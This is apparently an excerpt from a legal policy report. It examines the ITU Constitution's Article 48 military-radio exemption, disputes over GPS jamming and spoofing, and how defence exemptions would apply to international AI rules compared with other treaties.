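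Lithuania bases its reading on the duty in No. 203. Those who want a stricter rule can also cite Article 45, which bans harmful interference by any station. The Board quotes that ban when it lists governments' obligations. It also treats jamming and spoofing as direct breaches of No. 15.1 of the Radio Regulations, which prohibits unnecessary transmissions and false or misleading signals.

The argument from NATO's training does not prove much, because the dispute is mainly about jamming's effects on other countries, and an army can train on its own territory at low power without disturbing anyone abroad. Vallet, of the Bureau, made a related point about news reports that Iran was jamming Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, within its own borders. He said that international law did not, strictly speaking, prohibit this.

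No. 203 is easier to apply if one considers the jammer's target separately from other receivers. A jammer must interfere with an attacking drone's receiver to work, but the army may well be able to avoid interfering with an airliner 200 kilometres away. It could lower the power, point the antenna away from the border or transmit only while a drone is approaching. If the defence still works with these measures, they are "possible" even under the reading most favourable to the military.

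Russia's own account weakens its case under this test. An authority that sets the strength and duration of the signals can also reduce them, and Russia accepted that its ministries could discuss improvements. Israel's 15-minute limit shows that another government under threat found restrictions workable. Russia could reply that it faces longer and more frequent attacks, and that weaker signals would leave its power stations exposed. That might justify some interference abroad, but it would hardly justify daily interference across several countries without evidence that Russia has tried to reduce it.

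Spoofing is harder to justify than jamming. A crew usually notices when it loses GPS and can switch to other instruments, but it may not notice a false position. Article 47 of the Constitution also obliges states to prevent false or deceptive safety and identification signals. Whether a fake GPS signal falls under that article is debatable, but the Board cites it in these cases. An army that could stop a drone by jamming would struggle to explain why it needed to send false positions to civil aircraft.

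If an army jams at the lowest power it can for ten minutes during an attack, it complies with No. 203 even if it disrupts a few receivers across the border. Its conduct would be unlawful only if Article 45 applied without qualification, and No. 203, as the more specific rule, probably prevails. So Article 48 probably allows brief and carefully limited defensive jamming, but not the kind of interference the Baltic states describe.

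The Radio Regulations Board has not explained how far Article 48 extends. Its decisions on satellite navigation mention the article only once, in November 2024, when it said that a paragraph of a WRC-23 resolution on protecting satellite navigation should be read in the context of Articles 45, 47 and 48. The Board thereby accepted that Article 48 was relevant.

### Jamming during armed conflict

The ITU Constitution has no clause suspending it in wartime. In 2011 the UN's International Law Commission, which drafts statements of international law for governments to consider, concluded that war does not automatically end or suspend treaties. It listed the founding treaties of international organisations among those likely to continue, at least in part.

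The law of armed conflict largely replaces the radio rules between warring states. Armies have long jammed each other's radios, and few lawyers would expect an army to protect the signals that guide missiles to its own cities. The legal question is harder when jamming disrupts navigation for aircraft from a country outside the war.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a non-binding expert restatement of the law on cyber operations, has a rule against harmful interference with other states' protected radio use. The next rule preserves states' freedom over military radio installations. On their own, these two rules reproduce the conflict between Articles 45 and 48.

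The manual's wartime rules add some limits. They define a cyber attack as an operation reasonably expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Applied to radio, this definition would usually exclude jamming that only blocks a signal, but it could include spoofing meant to make an aircraft crash. The manual also forbids warring states from directing belligerent operations against neutral cyber infrastructure. That rule does not clearly cover the Baltic complaints, because a jammer aimed at a drone is not directed against a neutral airliner, even if it affects one.

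Two later manuals deal with military activities in space. The McGill Manual (2022) covers peacetime, including periods of tension, but not armed conflict. The Woomera Manual (2024) covers both peacetime and armed conflict. The difference matters because Russia is at war with Ukraine but not with Estonia, so the same Russian transmission can fall under wartime law towards Ukraine and peacetime law towards Estonia. Like the Tallinn Manual, both are the work of experts and do not bind states.

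According to ITU, the Board emphasised in July 2025 that a military conflict between two nations could not justify ignoring their ITU obligations to other countries and endangering lives there. The Board did not discuss the obligations the two nations have to each other.

A government might also argue that it had no other way to protect its nuclear power stations. General international law recognises a plea of necessity, but only if the measure was the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger and did not seriously impair an essential interest of the affected states, such as the safety of civil aviation. Self-defence does not help much either, because it justifies force against an attacker but not disruption to a neighbour that has attacked nobody.

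### What the ITU can do about a violation

The ITU's procedure works best if the government that receives the complaint also wants the interference to stop. In early 2026 France traced interference with one of its satellites to Iraq, where someone was transmitting illicitly in gaps in the satellite's frequencies. Iraq did not answer France's reports, but it acted, and the interference ended on 27 February. The Iraqi government had no stake in the transmission, but a state that jams for its own defence does, and the ITU can only ask it to stop.

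The Bureau can arrange meetings, help governments name contacts and write to officials above the regulator. In a long dispute about Italian radio stations that cause interference in neighbouring countries, its Director wrote to the Italian foreign ministry, though most of the affected countries still reported little progress. In March 2026 several Board members favoured a similar letter to a higher authority in Russia, but the Board's final decision did not include one.

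If governments disagree about the facts, the Bureau can organise international monitoring. This requires at least three stations, preferably in different regions, to listen to the same frequencies at the same times for three weeks. A 2021 campaign on shortwave interference succeeded on about 70 per cent of the frequencies it monitored. The new British case had only one frequency to check, so the Bureau thought there was a fair chance of hearing nothing. The Board told the Bureau to seek more information and, if necessary, arrange a meeting.

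The next step is to publish the case, which a resolution of the Plenipotentiary Conference allows the Board to do if the affected state asks. Jordan asked in November 2024, but the Board considered publication premature because the governments were still going to act. In March 2025 the Board ordered a general web page on satellite navigation interference. The page now names the accused states and reproduces the decisions. In March 2026 one member proposed publishing the Baltic case separately, but another pointed out that none of the three governments had requested it.

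The Board can also report an unresolved matter to the next WRC, as it decided to do with Iran's complaint about unauthorised Starlink terminals, which it had discussed at every meeting since March 2023. Iran wanted the ITU to suspend the satellite system's frequency assignments, but the Board said it had no authority to do so. The United States argued that the Board had already exceeded its mandate by interpreting the rules as it did. The case did not concern military radio, but it shows that a powerful government may reject even the Board's interpretation of the rules.

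Cancelling a jammer's register entry would do little to stop it, because a jammer does not need protection from interference. To apply pressure, the Board would have to threaten the entries of the state's other stations, and the Radio Regulations do not provide for that.

Arbitration could produce a binding ruling on Article 48, but a government that has not joined the optional protocol can stall the case by not appointing an arbitrator. A state that won would still have to rely on diplomacy to enforce the award. None of the Board's decisions on satellite navigation mentions arbitration.

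Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden also brought their evidence to the Assembly of the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Latvian Civil Aviation Agency's *ICAO Assembly Russia violated Chicago Convention and endangering civil aviation* reports that the Assembly identified Russia as the source and found that it had violated the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. ICAO's members thus condemned the conduct more directly than the Board had, without having to interpret Article 48.

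A state may also face political consequences within the ITU. At the Doha conference, Russia failed to win a seat on either the Board or the ITU Council for 2027–2030, according to ComNews' *Без выигрыша. Россия не смогла вернуть места в Радиорегламентарном комитете* (2026). Governments had many reasons to vote against Russia, so the effect of the jamming would be hard to isolate.

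## Whether Article 48 would apply to AI rules made at the ITU

Article 48 would exempt very little from AI rules made at the ITU, because it covers only military radio installations, and data centres and language models are not radio installations. Governments that wanted to keep their armed forces outside such rules would have to negotiate an exemption or attach a reservation. How they did so would depend on whether the rules were voluntary standards, new Administrative Regulations, an amendment to the Constitution, or a separate treaty for which the ITU only supplied the staff.

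### Voluntary standards and the 2022 resolution

The ITU's AI work so far consists mainly of standards, training and advice. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts over 470 AI standards and related publications, some still in development. Many concern networks, including how to use machine learning to run 5G systems. Others have less to do with telecommunications, such as a standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems and one on embodied AI, which controls physical machines such as robots.

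The ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and they do not bind states. An air force that ignores one breaks no rule, so it doesn't need the exemption in Article 48. A Recommendation can become compulsory later, for example if a national law requires it, in which case that law determines whether the air force must comply. If the Radio Regulations incorporate it by reference, Article 48 would apply, but only to the air force's radios.

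The ITU's main political text on AI is Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), which its Plenipotentiary Conference adopted that year. The resolution tells the ITU to continue its work on AI related to telecommunications "within its mandate and core competencies". It directs the Secretary-General to focus on networks that support AI and on AI that makes networks more efficient. It only invites states and companies to act, for example by sharing their experience.

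Neither Resolution 214 nor the Secretary-General's report mentions military uses. Resolution 214 imposes no duties on states, so a defence ministry had no reason to ask for an exemption. The delegates had not forgotten about armed forces, since they negotiated ten paragraphs on military radio at the same conference.

### Whether the ITU may regulate AI

Binding rules would need a basis in the ITU Constitution, which lets the organisation "make regulations" on telecommunication matters. The Constitution defines telecommunication as any transmission, emission or reception of signs, signals, writing, images, sounds or "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio, optical or other electromagnetic systems. "Intelligence" here has its old meaning of news or information, so the phrase does not cover artificial intelligence.

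Supporters of a wide ITU mandate can argue that using AI can involve telecommunications. If someone in Nairobi types a question to a chatbot, the text may travel to a data centre in Ireland and the answer back again. They can also cite the ITU's purposes, which include promoting a "broader approach" to telecommunications issues in the information economy and promoting safety of life through the cooperation of telecommunication services. The ITU already runs initiatives on AI for health, food systems and natural hazards, and lawyers often consider such practice when they interpret an organisation's founding treaty.

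The argument against is that these purposes all concern telecommunications, and the definition covers moving information rather than computing with it. A company can train a model inside one building without offering anyone a telecommunication service. States can hardly have intended in 1992 to make the ITU the regulator of every computer in the world, but that would follow from a literal reading that counts signals between chips as transmission by wire. Nor does the ITU regulate an activity just because it depends on telecommunications, as bank lending does.

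Some governments have tried to keep the ITU's AI work focused on telecommunications networks. Australia, Canada and the United States' *Draft new Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024), a proposal to the ITU's standardisation assembly in New Delhi, dealt with AI technologies "in support of telecommunications". By 2026 the United States wanted to prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation and ethics, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. The US position is only weak evidence that the Constitution allows such work, because governments often write down an existing limit to prevent arguments about it.

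The ITU can probably make binding rules on AI that runs telecommunication networks or disrupts them, but not on what models can do or how companies train them, including how much computing power they use. In a case close to the line, the UN trade and development body UNCTAD called for mandatory reporting after OpenAI notified it of activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times (Arete News, *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications*, 2026). A duty to report attacks that AI agents carry out over international networks would fit the ITU's purposes fairly well.

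A conference might still adopt a rule outside these limits. The ITU has no court to strike it down, so an objecting state would have to refuse its consent, make a reservation or go to arbitration.

### AI rules in the Administrative Regulations

General AI rules would fit better in the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs), the ITU's treaty on cross-border telecommunication services and networks, than in the Radio Regulations. A world conference on international telecommunications can revise the ITRs. Suppose such a conference required each state to test large AI models before anyone offered them across borders, and to report serious incidents.

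Suppose also that an army runs a large model in its own data centre and lets allied forces use it over a fibre-optic cable. Article 48 would not exempt this model, because No. 202 covers only radio installations, and neither the data centre nor the cable is one. A defence ministry might rely on the article's heading, "Installations for National Defence Services", which sounds wider than No. 202. If the allies connected by military satellite instead, Article 48 would exempt the satellite link but not the model.

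The army might also escape the rule because the duty in No. 37 covers only "telecommunication offices and stations" that carry international services or could cause interference abroad. A computer that analyses intelligence reports for its own ministry does not meet that description. The model that the allies use is a closer case because the cable carries traffic between countries, but the government could argue that the cable is the telecommunication service and the model is merely connected to it.

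No. 38 creates a similar problem for companies, because it covers only authorised "operating agencies", which run telecommunication installations that provide international services or could interfere with them. An AI company that reaches its customers over other firms' networks may not be an operating agency. If it also owns an undersea cable, it is one, at least for the cable.

Supporters of the rule could answer that the Constitution elsewhere makes the Administrative Regulations binding on all member states without these limits. But the same sentence describes the Regulations as rules that regulate the use of telecommunications, which raises the mandate question again. The drafters of an AI chapter would have to explain how it applied to computers, and they would probably decide at the same time whether it covered military ones.

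The Constitution does not prevent a conference from adding a defence exemption to the ITRs. The exemption could cover military data centres and models, with or without duties like those in No. 203, but it could not narrow the freedom that Article 48 gives states over military radio.

A state that lost this negotiation could make a reservation when it signed the revision. The Constitution allows that reservation to limit the state's later consent, even when the ITU presumes consent from silence. If the state consents expressly, it must maintain the reservation when it does so. A defence ministry could therefore seek an exemption for its own forces without winning a vote. Governments are used to attaching statements to ITU texts. ITU's *Final Acts of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (2022) list 89 numbered declarations. If many states made reservations about their armed forces, the result would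 resemble a general exemption, but with different wording for each country.

Other security powers in the Constitution are not limited to radio. Under No. 181, states may cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to their security, and under Article 35 they may suspend international services if they notify the other members. A government could use these powers to block a foreign chatbot, but they apply to other people's traffic and would not exempt an army from a rule about its own models.

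### Military radios that use AI

Article 48 matters if AI controls a military radio. Suppose a warship's radar uses a trained model to set its frequencies and the shape of its pulses. The radar is a military radio installation, so a rule that restricted the settings the model could use would limit the state's freedom "with regard to" that installation, and No. 202 would apply.

The duties in No. 203 would also apply. A crew that needs several minutes to change frequency can sometimes say that it could not have avoided interference. That excuse is less convincing when software can detect another user and change frequency within a fraction of a second. But a model that behaves unpredictably may cause interference that its operators did not expect. Their government could then say that the interference could not have been prevented, though a neighbouring country could answer that the model could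 have been tested before use.

A testing rule is harder to classify. If a contractor trains the radar's model in an ordinary data centre, a rule about training applies to the data centre, which is not exempt. The navy could object that having to test the model still restricts what it may install in its radar. This objection has some force if the rule covers only radar models, but much less if it covers all large models and the navy happens to put one in a radar.

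A government might stretch the exemption to cover the AI in a military drone. Such a drone may carry a camera, a model that recognises vehicles in the pictures, and a radio link to its operator. The link is plainly a military radio installation. The model would work with the radio switched off, so a rule on recognising targets does not concern radio. But the Constitution does not define "installation", so a government could claim that the whole drone is one.

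If that claim succeeded, a data centre with a satellite dish on its roof could qualify too. Almost all modern military equipment contains a radio, so Article 48 would exempt nearly all of it. A better test is whether the rule concerns what the equipment transmits or receives. Under that test, Article 48 would cover a rule about jamming by AI but not one about identifying targets in photographs.

Resolution 216 supports the narrower reading, because a state that invokes Article 48 commits to using particular frequency assignments for military radio. A government can list a radar's frequency under this procedure, but it has nothing to list for a language model, because a model has no frequency.

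The same division applies to commercial services. If soldiers used a company's chatbot through a military satellite terminal, the terminal and its frequencies could be exempt, but the company's servers would remain subject to whatever AI rules applied to them.

### The Doha conference and the review of the ITRs

Governments would have to agree to revise the ITRs before any of this could happen through them. According to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*, an expert group set up under Resolution 146 has already reviewed the treaty. The United States' *Proposed revisions to the draft final report* (2025) shows that the group was still drafting its conclusions in August 2025. On 7 November 2026, two days before the Doha conference opened, a group of African countries submitted a new proposal to amend Resolution 146.

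According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, governments were divided between proposals to reopen treaty negotiations and proposals to end the review process. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, opposed new negotiations because the 2012 conference on the ITRs had split over provisions about the internet. Provisions about AI would probably divide governments at least as much.

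The ITU's closing announcement gives no details of how the delegates resolved the dispute, and only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts. It was therefore unclear in early December 2026 whether a new treaty negotiation would follow. CircleID reports that 158 of the 179 participating states signed the Final Acts.

Arete News reports that governments agreed to expand the ITU's AI work, and CircleID lists AI standards for security and interoperability among the priorities. The ITU already does this kind of voluntary work.

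Resolution 214 was open for revision in Doha. Rutkowski counts six proposals to change it, from the United States, Australia, the Arab States, the African Telecommunication Union, the European group CEPT, and China, India and Viet Nam together. The American proposal would have prohibited work on governance, replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the text, and removed references to shared concerns. Rutkowski calls the other five modest, so they seem unlikely to have requested binding rules. It is unclear from the public accounts which changes the conference accepted, or whether the revised text mentions military uses.

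### Amending the Constitution

An amendment could settle both whether the ITU has a mandate over AI and whether the military exemption applies. Delegates could add AI to the ITU's purposes, add military AI systems to No. 202, or write a separate article on AI with its own duties for armed forces.

Under Article 55 of the ITU Constitution, any member state may propose an amendment. The proposal must reach the Secretary-General at least eight months before the Plenipotentiary Conference opens, and the Secretary-General publishes it at least six months before the opening. If the delegates adopt the amendment, they set the date it takes effect among states that have ratified it.

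An amendment needs votes from two-thirds of the accredited delegations, which is harder to reach than two-thirds of the votes cast. If all 179 states at Doha had been entitled to vote, an amendment would have needed 120 votes, and abstaining or leaving early would have had the same effect as voting against.

The deadline applies to the original proposal but not to changes, which states can propose at any time, even during the conference. If one government proposed an AI mandate before the deadline, another could propose adding a defence exemption in the final week. The changed text would still need a two-thirds majority, so a large enough group of states could refuse to support it unless it included the exemption.

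States must also accept or reject everything a conference adopts as one package. A parliament that supported the new AI powers but objected to the military exemption could not ratify one without the other. If it ratified neither, its country would remain under the old Constitution while others applied the new one.

The next ordinary conference is due in 2030. States can hold an extraordinary conference with a restricted agenda sooner if the previous conference has already decided on it, or if two-thirds of all members (130 of 194) request or approve it.

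ITU members have rarely used the amendment procedure in recent years. The latest amendment marked in the margins of the Constitution dates from 2010 and concerns how far a state may reduce its contributions. For the Doha conference, the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) asked for no change to any part of the Constitution or Convention, arguing that resolutions could change the ITU's policies more efficiently. Adding a new technology to the ITU's purposes would be a much bigger step than any recent amendment.

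### A separate treaty with the ITU as secretariat

States could also write a separate AI treaty and ask the ITU to organise its meetings, collect reports and keep its records. Article 48 would not become part of the treaty just because the ITU provided these services. The treaty would contain only the exemptions its parties agreed to, and they could copy Article 48, adopt a broader defence clause or cover military AI in full.

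No. 202 would not stop the AI treaty from restricting the models in a state's military radars, even if the state belonged to both treaties. It says only that states "retain" their "entire freedom" over military radio under the ITU's rules, so they can still give some of it up in another agreement, as they might in an arms control treaty. To keep states from arguing otherwise, the parties could add a sentence on how the two treaties fit together.

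Article 42 of the ITU Constitution already lets groups of states make special arrangements on telecommunication matters that do not concern the membership as a whole. The Secretary-General may act as depositary for these arrangements, keeping the official text and recording who has joined. The arrangements must not conflict with ITU rules on interference or on technical harm to other countries' services. A general AI treaty would probably go beyond telecommunication matters and so need its own legal basis.

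The ITU also serves AI bodies that other institutions created. The UN General Assembly set up an International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the ITU runs their joint secretariat with UNESCO and the UN technology envoy's office. According to the ITU report, the first Dialogue was scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The General Assembly decided what these bodies may do, and the ITU Constitution does not affect that.

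### Proposals for an international AI body

Prominent proposals for global AI institutions have tended to favour new bodies over the ITU. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke favourably of an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to Devex, the UN's advisory body on AI conceded that such a controversial idea was premature, and instead proposed a small AI office within the UN secretariat and a global fund with $10 billion in start-up money. The fund was supposed to address a concern about companies rather than armies, by ensuring that AI serves the public over commercial interests.

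In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a body closer to the ITU. Their International AI Organization would borrow from the UN's aviation and shipping agencies and certify whether countries meet agreed standards for overseeing AI. It would cover only civilian AI, so defence would be outside its rules without a clause like Article 48.

Diplomats also treat some military uses of AI as a separate subject. Arete News reports that the UN and the Red Cross have again called for binding prohibitions on autonomous weapons, and that governments will soon decide whether to begin negotiations. A government that wanted to keep defence out of a general AI treaty could argue that it belongs in those negotiations instead.

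The United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, currently opposes international control of AI. President Trump rejected it as a "globalist scheme" in September 2026, according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). If a later administration agreed to negotiate, it would probably insist on a broad defence exemption, and other governments would have to decide how much to concede in return for American participation.

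## Defence exemptions in AI agreements and in other treaties

Most of the general AI rules that governments have agreed so far exclude defence, including the Council of Europe's AI treaty, the EU's AI Act, and the UN resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. A future AI treaty would very probably exclude it too, or let each state do so. Such an exemption need not free armed forces from every duty. Exempt forces still have some duties under older treaties on aircraft, ships and nuclear material, and the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts nobody.

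### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Under Article 3, a state must apply the Convention to AI activities of public authorities, and of companies acting for them, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It must also address these risks when they come from other companies, but can choose how. The Convention mostly excludes research on systems not yet available for use.

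Article 3 treats national security and national defence separately. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. Article 3(4) excludes defence without any such conditions: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

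A government can choose whether to apply the Convention to its intelligence services, but the Convention does not cover its army's defence work. The Convention does not define "defence" or "national security". Defence normally means the armed forces and protection against attack, while national security can also include espionage and counter-terrorism.

Suppose an intelligence agency uses face recognition at a railway station to look for foreign spies, and an army uses similar software to identify enemy vehicles. The government may decide not to apply the Convention to the agency's system, though a court could still ask whether the system violates the right to privacy. The army's system is outside the Convention without any decision by the government, and only other law, such as the law of war, applies to it.

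According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), security measures that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law and respect the essence of those rights. They must also be necessary and proportionate where the relevant human rights treaty requires it. The Convention covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. On defence, the report adds only that international law continues to apply.

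*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024), by staff of the International Commission of Jurists, calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". ECNL (2023), a European organisation that supports civil society groups, had objected to such an exemption during the negotiations. It pointed out that other human rights treaties let states restrict rights for national security, but only through lawful, necessary and proportionate measures.

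Those treaties still bind a government that relies on the security exception, but it can skip the Convention's own duties on transparency, oversight and accountability, which are the parts written for AI. A state must file a declaration on how it will deal with private companies, but Article 3 doesn't require it to notify anyone when it relies on the exception. The ITU at least requires states to invoke their exemption explicitly. The European Commission (2025) has described security activities as "excluded from the scope of the Convention", although the text lets states choose whether to apply the Convention to them.

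The national security exception in Article 3(2) is better evidence of what governments want than the defence exception in Article 3(4). The drafters took Article 3(4) from the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, which excludes national defence from the organisation's work, so the wording reveals little about attitudes to AI. The statute did not require Article 3(2), and the organisation's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, does cover national security. The negotiators, who included the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan as well as European states, chose to add the national security exception.

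### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the AI Act treats defence and national security alike. It preserves member states' powers over national security and excludes AI systems to the extent that anyone sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies. It also covers systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes. The wording quoted here, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, dates from 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) later amended the Act to simplify its implementation.

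Both the intelligence agency and the army in the example fall outside the Act if their systems have no other use. They don't have to follow its rules even "so far as possible", the standard Article 48 sets for military radios. The Act also doesn't cover armed forces' use of a system that a company sold for civilian purposes, according to the end of recital 24 in DATUREX's copy.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* page reproduces the reasons for the exclusion. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. Defence policy is subject to public international law, which the legislators considered "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of force. This is a fair argument against regulating weapons through rules designed for products on a market. But there is no international treaty on military AI, so in practice the general law of war has to govern its use.

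The negotiators settled the wording in the final stages of their talks, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a German forum for constitutional law. A future court ruling could narrow the exclusion, according to the same analysis, because the EU's Court of Justice has taken a stricter view of national security in earlier cases. In 2020, for example, it applied EU privacy law to a British power to make phone companies give customers' data to the intelligence services, although the British government had argued that national security put the matter outside EU law. Officials may also struggle to separate national security from ordinary public security, which the Act does cover.

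If the analysis is right, the member states wrote a broader exclusion than the EU treaties required. The extra breadth is better evidence that states want exemptions than the part the treaties required.

### The UN's resolutions on AI

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists, who report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, and an annual Global Dialogue for governments and others. The preamble to its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), states that the resolution and the activities of both bodies are "limited to the non-military domain". The Assembly had no legal need to leave out military AI, because it may discuss any question of peace and security. Its records show that states adopted the text without a vote.

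The exclusion of military AI widened as diplomats revised the text. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase "non-military domain" appeared only in a description of the Global Digital Compact, an earlier UN agreement. The third revision, which the UN dates to June, added that the resolution itself "does not touch" the development or use of military AI. The fourth, of 17 July, extended the exclusion to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept that wording.

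This last change matters most for the scientists, who could have argued under the June wording that the resolution did not limit what they studied. Under the final wording, they should not assess, for example, how often targeting software mistakes civilians for soldiers, even though their reports are not binding. The resolution mentions only military purposes, so the panel could still study the intelligence agency's cameras at the railway station, which both European texts allow governments to exempt.

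The General Assembly had already made the same exclusion in March 2024, when it adopted resolution 78/265, an American proposal on safe and trustworthy AI that applies only to AI systems in the non-military domain.

Russia also left military uses out of its draft on AI governance, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved the draft in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant counts 42 abstentions and reports that the full Assembly will consider the draft in December. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies, the EU complained that it pre-empted another UN process, and Canada raised mainly procedural objections. None of the objections that EconoTimes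 reports concerned the absence of military AI.

Governments agree on exempting armed forces from AI rules, though they disagree about almost everything else in AI governance. A general AI treaty is therefore very likely to include a defence exemption, wherever they negotiate it. The AI texts so far also exempt armed forces more completely than Article 48 does, because they impose no duties of their own on the activities they exclude.

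There are two reasons to be cautious about treating these exemptions as precedents. The General Assembly has a separate committee for disarmament, so a resolution that omits military AI is partly leaving the topic to that committee. Also, none of these texts limits how powerful a model anyone may build. Governments negotiating such a limit would worry more about each other's armies and might not want to copy a clause written for a discussion forum or a product market.

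### Aircraft, warships, nuclear material and chemical weapons

Older treaties differ a good deal in what they still require of the forces they exempt.

| Treaty | What it exempts | What still binds the exempt party | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention on civil aviation (1944), Article 3 | State aircraft, including those in military, customs and police services | Permission to enter foreign airspace, and "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft | No international inspectors |
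| MARPOL, on pollution from ships (1973), Article 3(3) | Warships and other state ships on non-commercial service | Consistency with the treaty "so far as is reasonable and practicable" | The ship's own government |
| Model nuclear safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153 (1972), paragraph 14 | Nuclear material in military use other than explosives | No nuclear explosives, and reports on the exempt material | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but not during the military use |
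| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Nobody | The whole ban | International inspectors |

State aircraft are exempt from the Chicago Convention, so they do not get the overflight rights it gives civil aircraft and need permission to enter another country's airspace. States that invoked Article 48 gave up nothing comparable, because their satellites kept their places in the Master Register.

The duty of due regard is vague, and it applies when states write rules for their own aircraft. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing all 269 people on board, the members added a firmer rule. Article 3 bis, which they adopted in 1984, requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This rule covers air forces, which the civil aviation treaty had exempted forty years earlier.

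MARPOL is the closest of the four to Article 48. A government must take measures to keep its warships' conduct consistent with the treaty, but only measures "not impairing the operations or operational capabilities" of the ships. Foreign port inspectors cannot board a warship to check, so compliance depends on what each country requires of its own navy. In 1987 the US Congress extended the treaty's garbage rules to the American navy. Its ships could no longer throw plastic into the sea, so the navy had to develop machines to melt and compress it on board.

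The nuclear exemption exists because of submarines. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons, but it lets them use reactors to propel warships. These states accept inspections, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on nuclear material in peaceful use. A state that wants to move such material into a submarine must first inform the IAEA and promise not to make explosives with it. The state and the IAEA then agree, as far as possible, when safeguards will stop. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

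A state must claim the paragraph 14 exemption before an inspector asks questions, whereas governments waited to be questioned before they claimed the Article 48 exemption. But the IAEA learns little about what happens inside the submarine, since its consent "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity". By outside estimates, an American attack submarine carries about 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA considers 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in such material enough for a bomb, so one submarine reactor may hold enough for almost 20 bombs while nobody inspects it. No state appears to have completed an arrangement under paragraph 14, but Australia and Brazil, which plan to operate nuclear-powered submarines, have opened talks with the IAEA.

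### Why armies accepted the ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans its members from developing, making, keeping or using chemical weapons "under any circumstances". International inspectors visit military sites as well as chemical factories.

The ban on chemical weapons came when the two largest owners, the United States and the Soviet Union, no longer valued them highly. Masks and protective suits had made gas less effective against a prepared army, the wind could carry it the wrong way, and ageing shells were dangerous to store. In 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and destroy most of their stocks. The next year President George H. W. Bush dropped the American demand to keep 2 per cent of the stockpile until every state capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty. Since the treaty bound all its members equally, an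 army that gave up its gas could expect its rivals in the treaty to do the same.

The Convention also permits most other military uses of chemicals. An army can fuel rockets with toxic propellants and test gas masks with small quantities of nerve agent. It can still respond to a chemical attack with conventional weapons.

Inspection was harder to accept because an inspector looking for nerve gas might see an unrelated secret. In 1984 the United States proposed short-notice inspections at almost any site, but it later retreated from the proposal. The negotiators settled on a procedure called managed access. Any member can demand an inspection at any site in another member state. The host may cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers and ask the inspectors to choose rooms at random, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying.

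The United States still wanted more protection, and a 1998 US law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. That comes close to a defence exemption, although the treaty has none. No government has yet demanded a short-notice inspection, so nobody knows how well managed access would work in a real dispute.

In July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention finished destroying the more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared. Syria used sarin in 2017 despite having joined the treaty in 2013. But the treaty did lead to the destruction of the major military powers' declared arsenals, which a treaty covering only civilian chemicals could not have done.

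### The talks on military AI in late 2026

The separate talks on military AI have so far produced general principles and a decision to keep drafting, but no treaty.

The *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, adopted by the UN General Assembly in December 2024, affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, from design to retirement. This principle adds no new prohibition. In 2025 the Assembly adopted its first text on the risks of AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The presidents of the United States and China had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and the presidents' agreement was a political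 statement.

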